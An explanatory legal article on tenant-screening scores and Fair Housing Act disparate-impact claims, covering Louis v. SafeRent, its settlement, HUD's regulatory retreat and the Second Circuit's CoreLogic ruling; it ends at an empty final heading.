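# Tenant-screening algorithms and disparate-impact claims in housing: the SafeRent case

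## How tenant-screening scores and disparate-impact claims work

Tenant screening is the check a landlord makes on a rental applicant before offering a lease. In the United States, many landlords buy this check from tenant-screening firms, which sell reports, scores or recommendations about applicants. Renters have challenged some of these products under the Fair Housing Act, the 1968 law that bans discrimination in housing by race, national origin and other listed traits. *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, filed in federal court in Massachusetts in 2022 and settled in 2024 with no finding of liability, concerned the SafeRent Score, a number meant to predict how well an applicant will perform under a lease. The claim rested on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral rule can be unlawful if it harms a protected group disproportionately and lacks a justification. It therefore did not require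 proof that anyone wanted to keep Black or Hispanic renters out.

### What the landlord buys

Some screening products leave more of the judgment to the landlord than others. CrimSAFE, a criminal-records product from SafeRent under its earlier name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, leaves most of it to the landlord. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026), the landlord chooses which types of offense to look for, how serious they must be, and how far back to search, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. The software then filters a database of records from more than 800 jurisdictions. The landlord also decides whether its staff see the full record or only a notice that one exists. The report includes a "lease decision", which applies the landlord's criteria to the applicant's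 credit score and criminal history.

With the SafeRent Score, the firm does more of the screening itself. Most of what is public about the score comes from the plaintiffs' complaint, which was never tested at trial. The trial judge, Angel Kelley (2023), set out the complaint's allegations in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* and took them as true, as judges must at that stage.

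On this account, SafeRent's algorithm starts with an applicant's credit history, bankruptcy records, past-due accounts, payment performance and eviction history. The credit information includes non-tenancy debt, such as card or medical debt. The algorithm combines these factors according to their statistical significance in predicting lease performance and produces a score between 200 and 800, with higher scores meaning lower predicted risk. SafeRent does not disclose the weight of any factor or the specific sources of its data. Kelley observed that every input except eviction history is financial, and that even an eviction may follow from unpaid rent. A single year of financial trouble could therefore worsen several inputs at once.

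The landlord then sets a minimum score for approval and can set a second range for accepting applicants with conditions. SafeRent compares the applicant's score with these settings and returns "accept", "decline" or "conditional". Suppose an applicant scores 580. SafeRent would return "accept" to a landlord whose minimum is 560 and "decline" to one whose minimum is 600. If the second landlord had also set a conditional range of 550 to 599, the result would be "conditional" instead.

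SafeRent calculates the score and the landlord sets the cutoff, but the landlord does not know how the score is calculated and cannot change the algorithm. The U.S. Department of Justice made a related point in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2023), a brief giving the government's view of the law in a case to which it was not a party. According to the plaintiffs, the landlord receives the score and the recommendation but does not see what the algorithm considered.

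### What a voucher changes

SafeRent's score did not account for whether an applicant had a housing voucher. A voucher, often called Section 8, is a federally funded subsidy that pays part of a low-income tenant's rent directly to the landlord. State or local agencies run the program, and the share they pay depends on local rents, the tenant's income and the apartment's rent. Kelley also recounted the plaintiffs' point that a tenant who loses a job or faces another listed hardship may ask for an exemption from the minimum contribution.

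Suppose an apartment rents for $2,000 a month and the tenant has a voucher that covers 70%. The housing agency pays the landlord $1,400 and the tenant owes $600. If the tenant misses one payment, the landlord is short $600, or 2.5% of the year's rent. If a tenant without a voucher misses one payment, the landlord is short $2,000, or about 8.3%. The voucher holder would have to miss more than three payments to cost the landlord that much.

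A voucher reduces the amount of rent a landlord could lose if a tenant does not pay, but it does not remove every risk. The landlord may still worry about damage or the cost of an eviction, and a voucher does not by itself make a tenant more likely to pay the remaining $600 on time. Two applicants with identical records would receive the same SafeRent Score even if an agency paid most of the rent for only one of them.

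### The statute and the 2015 Supreme Court decision

Discrimination law distinguishes two kinds of claim. In a disparate-treatment case, the plaintiff must show a "discriminatory intent or motive", as when a landlord turns a family away because it is Hispanic. In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff challenges a rule that is neutral on its face, such as a minimum score for all applicants, because of its results.

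Two provisions of the Fair Housing Act matter for screening. Section 3604(a) makes it unlawful to refuse to rent, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny, a dwelling to any person because of race" or another listed trait. Section 3604(b) bans discrimination in the "terms, conditions, or privileges of sale or rental of a dwelling", and in related services. A screening firm neither sells nor rents homes, so a claim against it under Section 3604(a) depends on the words "otherwise make unavailable or deny".

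The Act does not list voucher status as a protected trait, so a voucher holder who sues under it has to connect the harm to a trait it does list, such as race or national origin. Massachusetts law also bans source-of-income discrimination, which means treating renters worse because of how they pay. Kelley noted that Massachusetts courts analyze disparate-impact claims in the same steps as federal courts.

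In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the words "because of race" do not require intent. A Dallas nonprofit had sued the Texas agency that distributes federal tax credits for low-income housing, arguing that it approved too many projects in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The agency had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed non-elderly units in areas where under 10% of residents were white, compared with 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were.

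The majority reasoned that "otherwise make unavailable" refers to the consequences of an action. The Act shares the phrase "because of" with federal employment laws, which the Court had already held to cover disparate impact. The majority also gave weight to the Act's history. When Congress amended it in 1988, all nine federal appeals courts that had considered the question had accepted disparate-impact claims, and Congress kept the operative wording. Congress also added exemptions that would have been pointless if the Act covered only intentional discrimination. For example, one lets landlords refuse people convicted of making or distributing illegal drugs, which is not intentional race discrimination.

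The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the doctrine but set limits on it. A plaintiff must identify a policy that causes a statistical disparity, not just show that the disparity exists. The majority called this a "robust causality requirement" and said it keeps defendants from being held liable for disparities they did not create. Defendants must also be allowed to explain the valid interest that a policy serves. The law targets "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" and does not let courts second-guess a choice between two reasonable approaches. The majority worried that loose standards would push landlords and public bodies into racial quotas, which would raise constitutional problems. It therefore urged judges to examine the plaintiff's initial case carefully and resolve these suits promptly.

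Some of these limits matter less for a challenge to a score than for the Texas claim. For example, the majority doubted that a developer's one-time decision about where to build is a policy at all, but a minimum score that a landlord applies to every applicant plainly is one. Causation is harder to show, because a score combines many factors and a landlord may have other reasons for rejecting an applicant. Courts also disagree about how much the word "robust" adds. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit does not treat it as a new rule, but it cited a decision in which the Fifth Circuit read the 2015 opinion as more demanding than the federal regulation.

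### The three-step test, with numbers

That regulation comes from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Act with the Department of Justice. In 2013 HUD codified a burden-shifting test, in which the duty to prove something passes from one side to the other and back. In January, HUD (2026) proposed deleting the regulation and leaving the standard to the courts. The deletion was still pending when HUD (2026) issued a supplemental notice in August. The Second Circuit applied the test in its February 2026 decision.

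Suppose a landlord accepts every applicant above a minimum score, and 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply. All figures in this example are fictional.

In the first step, the plaintiff must prove that the practice "caused or predictably will cause a discriminatory effect". Lawyers call this showing the prima facie case, and if it fails, the landlord does not have to justify the practice. In group A, 600 applicants pass (60%), and in group B, 800 pass (80%), so members of group A are twice as likely to be turned down (40% against 20%). The cause is easy to identify here because the score alone determines who passes. If the landlord also rejected people for incomplete forms, the plaintiff would have to separate those rejections from the ones that the score produced.

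The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit also requires proximate cause at this step, meaning a link between conduct and harm that is direct enough for legal liability. Showing that the defendant could have foreseen the harm is not enough. A landlord that rejects applicants under its own cutoff will have trouble denying a direct link, but a firm that supplied the score can more easily dispute one because the landlord's choices come between the score and the rejection.

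**Step two: the defendant proves a justification.** The landlord must prove that the practice is necessary to achieve one or more "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interests". Collecting rent is an obvious candidate. Suppose the landlord shows that 10% of accepted applicants fall behind on rent, and produces good evidence that 30% of rejected applicants would have done so. If the rate without screening would have been 16%, the cutoff lowers it to 10%, and the landlord has a strong case at this step. If the evidence had put both groups at 10%, the cutoff would not have reduced late rent, and the plaintiff would win without having to propose a better alternative.

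**Step three** applies if the landlord succeeds at step two. The plaintiff can still win by proving that "another practice that has a less discriminatory effect" could serve the same interest. For example, the plaintiff's expert might build a score that drops non-tenancy debt and counts voucher payments, then test it on the same 2,000 people.

| | Group A passes | Group B passes | Gap | Accepted applicants who fall behind |
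|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current score | 600 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 | 20 points | 140 of 1,400 (10%) |
| Alternative score | 750 of 1,000 | 820 of 1,000 | 7 points | 157 of 1,570 (10%) |

The alternative still favors group B, but it only has to reduce the disparity. More people fall behind in total because more people pass, but the rate is the same, and the rate matters more to a landlord with a fixed number of apartments. With 500 apartments to fill, about 50 tenants would fall behind under either score. The plaintiff should win on these numbers, but the outcome would be much less certain if the alternative raised the rate to 12% or 13%. The test does not specify how much extra risk a landlord must accept before an alternative stops serving its interest.

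The outcome of a case can depend on who carries the burden of proof at this last step. In the Texas litigation, the trial court required the state agency to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, and ruled against the agency when it could not. The appeals court reversed because HUD's regulation requires the plaintiff to prove that such an alternative exists.

This is hard for a renter challenging a secret formula, because the firm holds the weights and much of the data that an expert would need to build and test a rival score, so it matters when the renter has to do it. SafeRent and its co-defendant, a Boston property manager, argued that the complaint itself had to show that the score was an artificial, arbitrary and unnecessary barrier. The U.S. Department of Justice answered that this would move the third step to the start of the case. An alternative has to serve the defendant's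 stated interest, and the defendant has not yet had to state one when the plaintiff files the complaint.

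## Louis v. SafeRent: the claim, the federal brief, the ruling and the settlement

On May 27, 2021, the Boston property manager Metropolitan Management Group turned down Mary Louis for an apartment in Malden, Massachusetts. Louis is a Black woman whose housing voucher pays about 69% of her rent. Metropolitan told her by email that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy and that her SafeRent Score was lower than its standards allowed. She offered references from two landlords and from employers to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for at least 16 years. Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". Louis then rented elsewhere for $200 more a month, with fewer amenities and in a high-crime area.

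This account comes from the *Amended Complaint* (2022), which Louis filed with a second renter, Monica Douglas, and a nonprofit. Douglas is also Black, and her voucher pays about 57% of her rent. She wanted to leave her badly maintained apartment after a shooting on the site, so she applied to a complex in Canton, Massachusetts. The manager there, Corcoran Management Company, rejected her in July 2021 based on a "deny comment" from the screening. Her record included an eviction, which she said happened because the landlord wanted the unit for a relative. Her first appeal failed, but Corcoran accepted her after a local housing group, City Life/Vida Urbana, helped her write a second one. She stayed in the old apartment until mid-November.

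If Metropolitan could not depart from SafeRent's result, SafeRent in effect decided Louis's application. But Corcoran did depart from the result in Douglas's case, which suggests that landlords could overrule the score when they chose to. SafeRent (2022) made this argument in its motion to dismiss. It also pointed out that neither woman had stated her score or the landlord's cutoff, so the complaint does not show how far below the cutoff either of them fell.

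### Who sued whom, and for whom

Louis and Douglas filed suit on May 25, 2022 and amended the complaint that August. Both sued SafeRent, only Louis sued Metropolitan, and neither sued Corcoran. The nonprofit, Community Action Agency of Somerville, sued SafeRent on its own behalf. Its staff help voucher holders find apartments. Voucher holders who find nothing within 120 days need an extension from the housing authority to keep their vouchers. According to the agency, every rejection over a low score took up more of its staff's time.

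The complaint listed five overlapping classes, which Kelley treated as two kinds:

- Black and Hispanic voucher holders who sought housing in Massachusetts and lost it because of their SafeRent Score.
- All voucher holders in the same position, whatever their race.

Only the first group could sue under the Fair Housing Act. The second relied on the Massachusetts ban on source-of-income discrimination. The plaintiffs estimated that more than 1,500 Black and 1,900 Hispanic voucher holders looked for an apartment in the state each year. They based this estimate on the number of voucher holders who move, not on SafeRent's records, so it does not show how many of these people SafeRent scored.

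### From credit scores to rejected applicants

The plaintiffs had no data on who passed SafeRent's screening. They relied instead on national credit statistics for October 2021, compiled by the Urban Institute, a research organization.

| Consumers | Median credit score | Share with subprime scores |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 612 | 45.1% |
| Hispanic | 661 | 31.5% |
| White | 725 | 18.3% |

Black consumers were about two and a half times as likely as White consumers to have a subprime credit score, which is low enough to bring worse loan terms. The plaintiffs reasoned that a tenant-screening score based in significant part on credit history would also be lower for Black and Hispanic applicants, and that landlords would therefore reject more of them.

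SafeRent objected that the complaint contained "no comparison of housing outcomes" between Black and Hispanic voucher holders and other voucher holders. It also attacked the two inferences that the plaintiffs used in place of outcomes. One was that disparities in credit history carry over to the whole score. SafeRent argued that other inputs, such as rental payments or eviction history, might offset credit history. This is possible, but SafeRent offered no figures to show that it happens.

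The other inference is from the general population to voucher holders, and SafeRent had a better point here. Vouchers go to people with low incomes, who tend to have poor credit in every racial group. Suppose that 50% of White voucher holders and 54% of Black voucher holders had subprime scores. These invented numbers are compatible with the national ones, because most White consumers with good credit would never qualify for a voucher. The gap would then be 4 points among voucher holders, compared with about 27 in the general population. The national figures cannot show the real gap among voucher holders. It may well be much wider than 4 points, since the plaintiffs also pleaded large racial differences in wealth, which income limits do not remove.

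Voucher status is another way to connect the score to race. By the plaintiffs' figures, about 24% of Massachusetts voucher holders are Black and 31% are Hispanic. If the score ignores the value of a voucher, it hurts a group that is more than half Black or Hispanic, even if credit scores among voucher holders do not differ by race. This argument compares voucher holders with all other applicants, so it also requires data on the race of those other applicants.

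SafeRent's argument that the source-of-income claim was "even weaker" than the race claim is hard to accept. Eligibility rules limit vouchers to people with low incomes, and the plaintiffs cited a 2012 federal report that put the median credit score in low- and moderate-income areas at the 34th percentile, compared with the 52nd elsewhere. SafeRent replied that housing authorities may turn away voucher applicants with poor credit, which could leave voucher holders with better scores than other low-income people. It cited a New Jersey case in support, but no data on how often authorities do this.

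### The federal government's brief

The U.S. Department of Justice and HUD filed their statement of interest on January 9, 2023, while the motions to dismiss were pending. They addressed the legal questions of what a plaintiff must plead in a disparate-impact case and whether the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant-screening firms.

The departments rejected the demand that the complaint include statistics specific to voucher holders. They argued that courts often do not require that much detail even later in a case, and that a federal court in New York had allowed plaintiffs to rely on national statistics at the summary-judgment stage. They also disputed SafeRent's claim that plaintiffs must challenge a formula as a whole. The federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts had previously let plaintiffs challenge a single element of a voucher lottery, its preference for local residents. The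 departments read the Supreme Court's "robust" causality requirement as describing how carefully a court must analyze causation, not as raising the amount of detail or evidence that a complaint must contain.

SafeRent had relied heavily on a HUD handbook under which owners "may reject an applicant for a poor credit history". The departments answered that the handbook covers a different housing program. HUD's guidebook for the voucher program lists factors that owners may consider, such as payment of rent and care of the apartment, and does not mention credit scores. Even where owners are allowed to run credit checks, they are still subject to disparate-impact law. The departments' answer is legally sound, but SafeRent has a fair practical complaint, since HUD itself had described credit checks as a way to judge whether an applicant can pay on time.

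On the second question, the departments argued that the Act prohibits certain conduct regardless of who engages in it. Courts had already applied it to lenders, insurers and appraisers. A firm whose own conduct makes housing unavailable because of race can therefore be liable even if it owns no housing.

In a footnote, the departments declined to take a position on any other issue, "including the application of the law to the facts of this case". Elsewhere in the brief, they came close to applying the law to the facts when they argued that the plaintiffs' statistics were sufficient for a complaint, but this concerned only whether the allegations would support a claim if true. The government presented no evidence of its own about the score. In its reply, filed on February 17, SafeRent (2023) continued to argue that the complaint showed no significant disparity caused by the firm and that the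 Act does not apply to vendors that make no housing decisions.

### The ruling of July 26, 2023

Kelley let the housing claims go forward and dismissed the consumer-protection claims. Kelley took the allegations as true and decided only whether they made the claims plausible. Kelley therefore allowed the plaintiffs to try to prove that the SafeRent Score disadvantages Black, Hispanic or voucher-holding applicants, but did not find that it does.

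The defendants first argued that some plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. Metropolitan claimed that Louis had not shown an injury, but Kelley pointed to the extra $200 a month and the worse apartment. SafeRent claimed that the Somerville agency had described only a vague diversion of resources. Kelley answered that spending extra staff time on rehousing clients is a concrete injury. SafeRent also argued that Louis and Douglas could not complain of discriminatory rental terms, because Louis never received an offer and Douglas did not allege that her offer was worse than anyone else's. Kelley replied that being able to rent at all is one of the "privileges" the Act protects.

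SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act did not cover it because landlords, not SafeRent, make housing decisions. Kelley answered that the Act contains no such limit. Kelley also found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that SafeRent had authority over those decisions in practice, because it alone controlled the calculation and landlords relied on the result. Kelley cited an earlier ruling in the Connecticut case against the same firm, in which the court warned that a landlord could otherwise escape the Act by having an intermediary discriminate for it. The Massachusetts housing law is narrower and lists the kinds of actor it covers, so Kelley relied on a separate provision that makes it unlawful to aid or abet a violation.

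On July 20, six days before Kelley ruled, the trial judge in the Connecticut case found that the plaintiffs had not proved that SafeRent made housing unavailable. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, a summary of the case with its docket, SafeRent submitted that decision to Kelley on July 24, and Kelley refused further briefing on it. In a footnote to the ruling, Kelley distinguished the Connecticut decision because it came after the parties had exchanged evidence and gone to trial, and because it concerned a different screening product. Both distinctions are fair, but the first also shows how little a win at this stage guarantees, since the Connecticut plaintiffs had survived a motion to dismiss too.

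Kelley sided with the federal government in rejecting the defendants' claim that the complaint itself had to show an "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary" barrier. The Supreme Court had used that phrase to describe the policies the law targets, not to add a requirement for complaints. Even if the Court had added one, the plaintiffs had alleged enough to suggest that relying on credit history was arbitrary and unnecessary. Kelley left the dispute over HUD's guidance for a later stage.

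SafeRent argued that the complaint did not show a disparity because it had no data on housing outcomes, and Metropolitan added that the complaint contained nothing about the people who had applied to its properties. Kelley accepted the plaintiffs' inference that if a lower credit score makes rejection more likely, and if Black and Hispanic people and voucher holders tend to have lower scores, then a policy that relies on credit scores will affect them disproportionately. That is enough for a complaint, because the legal test includes practices that "predictably will cause" a discriminatory effect. Kelley did not separately consider whether the racial gap in credit persists among voucher holders, and the plaintiffs would probably have needed evidence on that point at trial.

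On causation, the defendants argued that something other than credit history might explain any disparity. Kelley replied that the plaintiffs could not be expected to plead the weight of each input when SafeRent keeps the weights secret, and left the question of which input mattered for later. The defendants also argued that SafeRent had not created the inequalities behind the credit data. Kelley wrote that this did not matter, because the defendants had "decided to rely on those inequities" when they provided and used the score. Kelley again rejected the argument that landlords make the final decision, since more than one party can contribute to the same harm.

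Kelley did not address another of SafeRent's arguments. The plaintiffs wanted a court order requiring the firm to monitor its results for discrimination against Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent replied that it would have to collect applicants' race to do so, and that courts had found landlords in violation of the Act for asking about it. It is indeed hard for a firm to check whether its score treats racial groups differently if it does not know the race of the people it scores.

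**Consumer protection.** SafeRent won dismissal of the claims under chapter 93A, the Massachusetts law against unfair business practices. Conduct generally has to be egregious to count as unfair under that law, and Kelley found no allegation that SafeRent had acted in an immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous way. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the claims were dismissed because the conduct did not occur in trade or commerce, but this does not match the ruling. The results under the two laws differed because only the consumer claim required bad conduct.

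### What the settlement pays and changes

The parties settled before trial. They met with a mediator, a retired judge, on November 6, 2023, negotiated for another six weeks and filed the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) on March 28, 2024. In the agreement, SafeRent denied any wrongdoing. Both sides said they settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of further litigation. No class member objected to the settlement. Kelley approved it on November 20 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024), which bars anyone from treating the settlement as an admission of fault.

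SafeRent agreed to pay $1.175 million into a fund for class members and up to $1.1 million for their lawyers' fees and costs, for a maximum of $2.275 million. The court awarded the full $1.1 million. The fund also had to cover settlement administration and $10,000 each for Louis and Douglas. If administration cost only the $75,000 that SafeRent had to advance, about $1.08 million would have been left for the class. The Community Action Agency of Somerville (2024) settled with SafeRent separately. The agreement is with SafeRent alone, and the final order dismisses only the claims against SafeRent, so it is not clear from either document how Louis's claims against Metropolitan ended.

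To receive money, people had to file a claim and show, with documents or a sworn statement, that they had held a voucher. The race-based class covered rejections from May 25, 2020, and the class open to all voucher holders covered rejections from May 25, 2021. Both periods ended on April 25, 2024, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts issued its *Order Certifying Class for Settlement Purposes* (2024).

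The agreement also changes what SafeRent sells, for five years. The firm had to start within twelve months of signing, so the limits should end by about March 2030. How they work depends on which version of the score a landlord buys:

- With the "affordable" version, SafeRent no longer provides a score or an accept/decline recommendation. The landlord gets a report with the underlying information.
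- With the "market" and "no-credit" versions, the landlord must certify that the applicant does not currently receive a voucher. Without that certification, SafeRent again provides only the report.

SafeRent must also train landlords on these differences. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) described the firm's reports as "AI-generated". In its own marketing, which the plaintiffs quoted, SafeRent called the product a "rules-based tenant screening tool".

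The agreement still lets SafeRent pass on credit reports and third-party credit scores, such as FICO scores, as long as it names the source. A landlord can still reject a voucher holder for old card debt, but now has to look at the record and make that decision. This could help someone like Louis, who had 16 years of good rental history to weigh against her credit. It could also make little difference if landlords replace the SafeRent cutoff with a FICO cutoff. The agreement also doesn't require SafeRent to check whether a landlord's certification is true.

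The payments are limited to people who sought housing in Massachusetts, but the limits on scores apply to SafeRent's customers generally, and those clauses do not mention any state. The case page of class counsel Cohen Milstein, *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, describes protection for voucher holders in Massachusetts, whereas a news report that the firm reposted describes the change as nationwide. The text of the agreement supports the nationwide reading. A voucher holder in Texas should therefore benefit from the limits but cannot claim a payment. That person has not given up any right to sue, because only class members released their claims.

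SafeRent can bring back a score for voucher holders during the five years if the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights organization, finds it valid for them. The two sides can agree on a different validator. The clause does not define "valid" or set a maximum disparity. In a press release, Cohen Milstein described validation as a condition for any new score SafeRent wants to use "after five years", but in the agreement it is one of the practices that last for five years.

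It is unclear whether any score has passed this test. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reported no further developments in the case as of May 2025, but this is weak evidence either way because the validation clause does not require anyone to file the result with the court.

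## The federal retreat, the CoreLogic appeal and the claims that remain

In January 2023, the federal government argued in *Louis* that the Fair Housing Act can reach tenant-screening firms. After a change of administration, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, on April 23, 2025. The order makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

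The order directs every agency to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. HUD and the Department of Justice had 45 days to review pending Fair Housing Act proceedings that relied on disparate impact, and all agencies had 90 days to review existing consent judgments and permanent injunctions. The SafeRent settlement is between private parties, and the government had only filed a brief in the case, so the order gives agencies no obvious way to reopen it. An executive order also cannot amend the Act, so this one gives landlords and screening firms no defense against private suits.

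According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a HUD memorandum of September 16, 2025 directs the department's resources toward cases with clear evidence of intentional discrimination. A complaint like Louis's, which concerns the effects of a formula, would rank low under that policy. In *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the National Apartment Association, a landlord group, listed the memorandum among several "significant" changes in enforcement priorities.

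The decline in enforcement is hard to measure. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), which the SafeRent settlement names as validator, collects complaint figures each year. HUD and the Department of Justice refused to share their data for NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report*, for the first time since the series began in 1996. Private fair-housing groups and the Department of Justice handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down 13% from 24,001 in 2024. NFHA says federal funding cuts forced some private groups to close temporarily and most to reduce services. The totals cover every kind of housing discrimination, and more than 55% of the complaints concerned disability, so the totals do not show what happened to disparate-impact cases about screening.

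### HUD's 2024 guidance on tenant screening

A year before the executive order, HUD (2024) had published guidance on how the Act applies to tenant screening, an industry it described as hundreds of firms earning about $1 billion a year. Under the guidance, a firm could be liable for facilitating a discriminatory decision even if the landlord formally made it. Providing a score or recommendation would often be enough for liability, particularly if the firm had helped choose the criteria, standards or weights. HUD cited Kelley's ruling in support. The guidance closely fits the SafeRent Score, since SafeRent chose both the inputs and the weights.

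HUD does not appear to have formally withdrawn this guidance. In April 2026, HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) listed eight documents that had lost effect in September 2025. The list included a companion document on digital housing advertising, issued the same day as the screening guidance, but not the screening guidance itself. The screening guidance was also missing from a second list, of 13 documents, which Renee Williams of the National Low Income Housing Coalition set out in *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (2026). That list included HUD's 2016 guidance on criminal records and a 2024 document on source-of-income restrictions.

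Still, the omission probably won't help renters much. Guidance does not bind courts, and HUD is continuing its review under a policy of keeping only documents that are necessary and reduce compliance burdens. A document that warns screening firms about liability will be hard to justify under that standard. HUD could also leave the guidance in place and not bring the cases it describes.

### The rule HUD has proposed to delete

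HUD adopted its disparate-impact rule in 2013, two years before the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act. In 2020 HUD issued a revised rule meant to reflect the Court's decision, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the revision before it took effect. HUD reinstated the 2013 rule in 2023.

On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed to remove the rule without replacing it. It argued that case law had changed since 2013 and that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which requires judges to find the best reading themselves. HUD allowed 30 days for comments instead of its usual 60, reasoning that removing the rule would not "affect any rights or obligations".

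As of early December 2026, HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule repealing its disparate-impact regulations. Some early accounts were misleading. The title of the law firm Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) implies a completed repeal, but the text describes a plan. In August, HUD still called the repeal a proposal and opened another 60-day comment period, which ran into October. It accepted new comments only on a related change to its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in federally funded programs.

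Even if HUD deleted all its disparate-impact regulations, renters could still sue under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court found disparate-impact liability in the words of the statute. HUD confirmed in its withdrawal notice that people may file private suits in federal or state court within two years of the alleged discrimination. Title VI differs because the Court reads the statute itself to ban only intentional discrimination. Disparate-impact liability under that law exists only in agency regulations, so an agency can end it by deleting them, as the Department of Justice did with its own in December 2025.

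Only Congress or the Supreme Court could remove the underlying claim. In January, the Court declined to review a Second Circuit mortgage-discrimination decision that involved disparate impact and causation, according to Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026). The denial does not endorse the Second Circuit's ruling, but it leaves existing law in place.

Repeal would still matter in court, despite HUD's assurance. Kelley relied on the regulation's "predictably will" wording in *Louis*, and the regulation also places the burden on the plaintiff at the last step of the test. Without it, judges would have to rely on earlier decisions for both points, and courts in different parts of the country could reach different conclusions. Repeal could also hurt defendants if a court placed that last burden on them.

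### Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic

Courts have also limited private suits. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for SafeRent, under its former name CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, in a case about CrimSAFE.

Carmen Arroyo rented a one-bedroom apartment in Windham, Connecticut. Her son Mikhail had suffered a traumatic brain injury in a 2015 accident, and in April 2016 she asked to move into a two-bedroom apartment in the same building so that he could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, ran his details through CrimSAFE, which returned the result "Record(s) Found". The on-site manager then told Arroyo that the application had failed.

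The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. CrimSAFE flagged it because WinnResidential had set the software to look for such records, and it might not have appeared under another landlord's settings. WinnResidential had also blocked on-site staff from seeing full reports because it worried that leasing commissions might influence their decisions. Staff received a report with instructions to "verify the applicability" of the record and follow the landlord's policies. Instead, the leasing agent told Arroyo that her son could not move in.

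Arroyo did not learn what the charge was until December 2016, and she learned in April 2017 that it was no longer pending. WinnResidential let Mikhail move in that June, ten days after a hearing at the state civil-rights commission. In that proceeding, the landlord said it did not know the facts behind the record because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic maintained that the landlord made the decision.

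Arroyo settled with WinnResidential and sued CoreLogic in 2018 together with the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group. They argued that screening by criminal record disproportionately excludes Hispanic and Black applicants. The judge ruled for CoreLogic on that claim in 2023, after a ten-day trial without a jury.

CoreLogic won the appeal, but the Second Circuit held, as Kelley had in *Louis*, that the Act does not exclude any class of defendant, including screening firms. The trial judge had treated coverage as a separate question to answer before the three-step test. The appeals court moved the question into the first step, where the plaintiff must prove that the defendant's practice caused the harm.

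Arroyo failed at that stage for lack of proximate cause. The court took the standard from *Bank of America v. City of Miami* (2017), in which the Supreme Court required a "direct relation" between the conduct and the injury and refused to extend liability past the first step in the causal chain. Here, CoreLogic supplied the software, but WinnResidential configured it, controlled who saw the report and rejected the application, so CoreLogic's conduct was several steps removed from the denial.

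Arroyo argued that it should be enough for CrimSAFE to make housing harder to obtain. The court replied that countless people's actions do that. She also said CoreLogic could have stopped landlords from searching for old records or for charges without convictions. The court answered that federal law allows firms to report charges less than seven years old, and that a duty to withhold lawful information would extend liability too far. It also rejected her complaint that CoreLogic had hidden the details from on-site staff, because staff could see full reports unless the landlord changed the settings.

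Arroyo's last argument matters most for the SafeRent Score. In employment law, the "cat's paw" theory can make a company liable when a biased supervisor causes an unsuspecting executive to fire someone. Arroyo argued that WinnResidential had likewise acted on CoreLogic's judgment. The Second Circuit responded that the theory applies only when the decision-maker is a "mere conduit" for someone else. WinnResidential had applied its own screening policies, which "did not originate with CoreLogic".

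The court did not decide whether WinnResidential's policy had an unlawful disparate impact. It reviewed the finding on proximate cause only for clear error, the deferential standard that appeals courts apply to a trial judge's findings of fact. Another judge who heard evidence about a different product, or about landlords who defer to the product more, could reach a different result without contradicting this decision.

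### The advocacy group's standing

The Second Circuit dismissed the Connecticut Fair Housing Center's claim for lack of standing. The group had spent money investigating CoreLogic, helping applicants and revising its training on criminal records. The court relied on *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that an organization cannot "spend its way into standing" by opposing conduct it dislikes. The group had tried to drop its claim five months after oral argument, but the Second Circuit refused because withdrawal would by then have saved little time or money.

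Kelley had accepted the Somerville agency's standing in *Louis* a year before the 2024 decision, because the agency spent extra staff time rehousing its clients. That finding would face a harder test today, but the agency would have a better argument than the Connecticut group. The Supreme Court preserved an older decision, *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), in which an owner's false information disrupted a housing group's counseling and referral service. An agency that helps voucher holders find apartments, and has to start again after each rejection, resembles that group more closely than an organization that chooses to campaign against a product does. An individual renter like Louis does not depend on this argument.

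There is no sign that anyone obtained further review. The usual 90-day deadline for asking the Supreme Court to hear the case passed in May 2026, although an extension or a request for rehearing would have moved it. Law360's page for *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. Corelogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* lists no coverage after the February decision, but this is only weak evidence that nothing followed.

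### Would the same reasoning protect the SafeRent Score?

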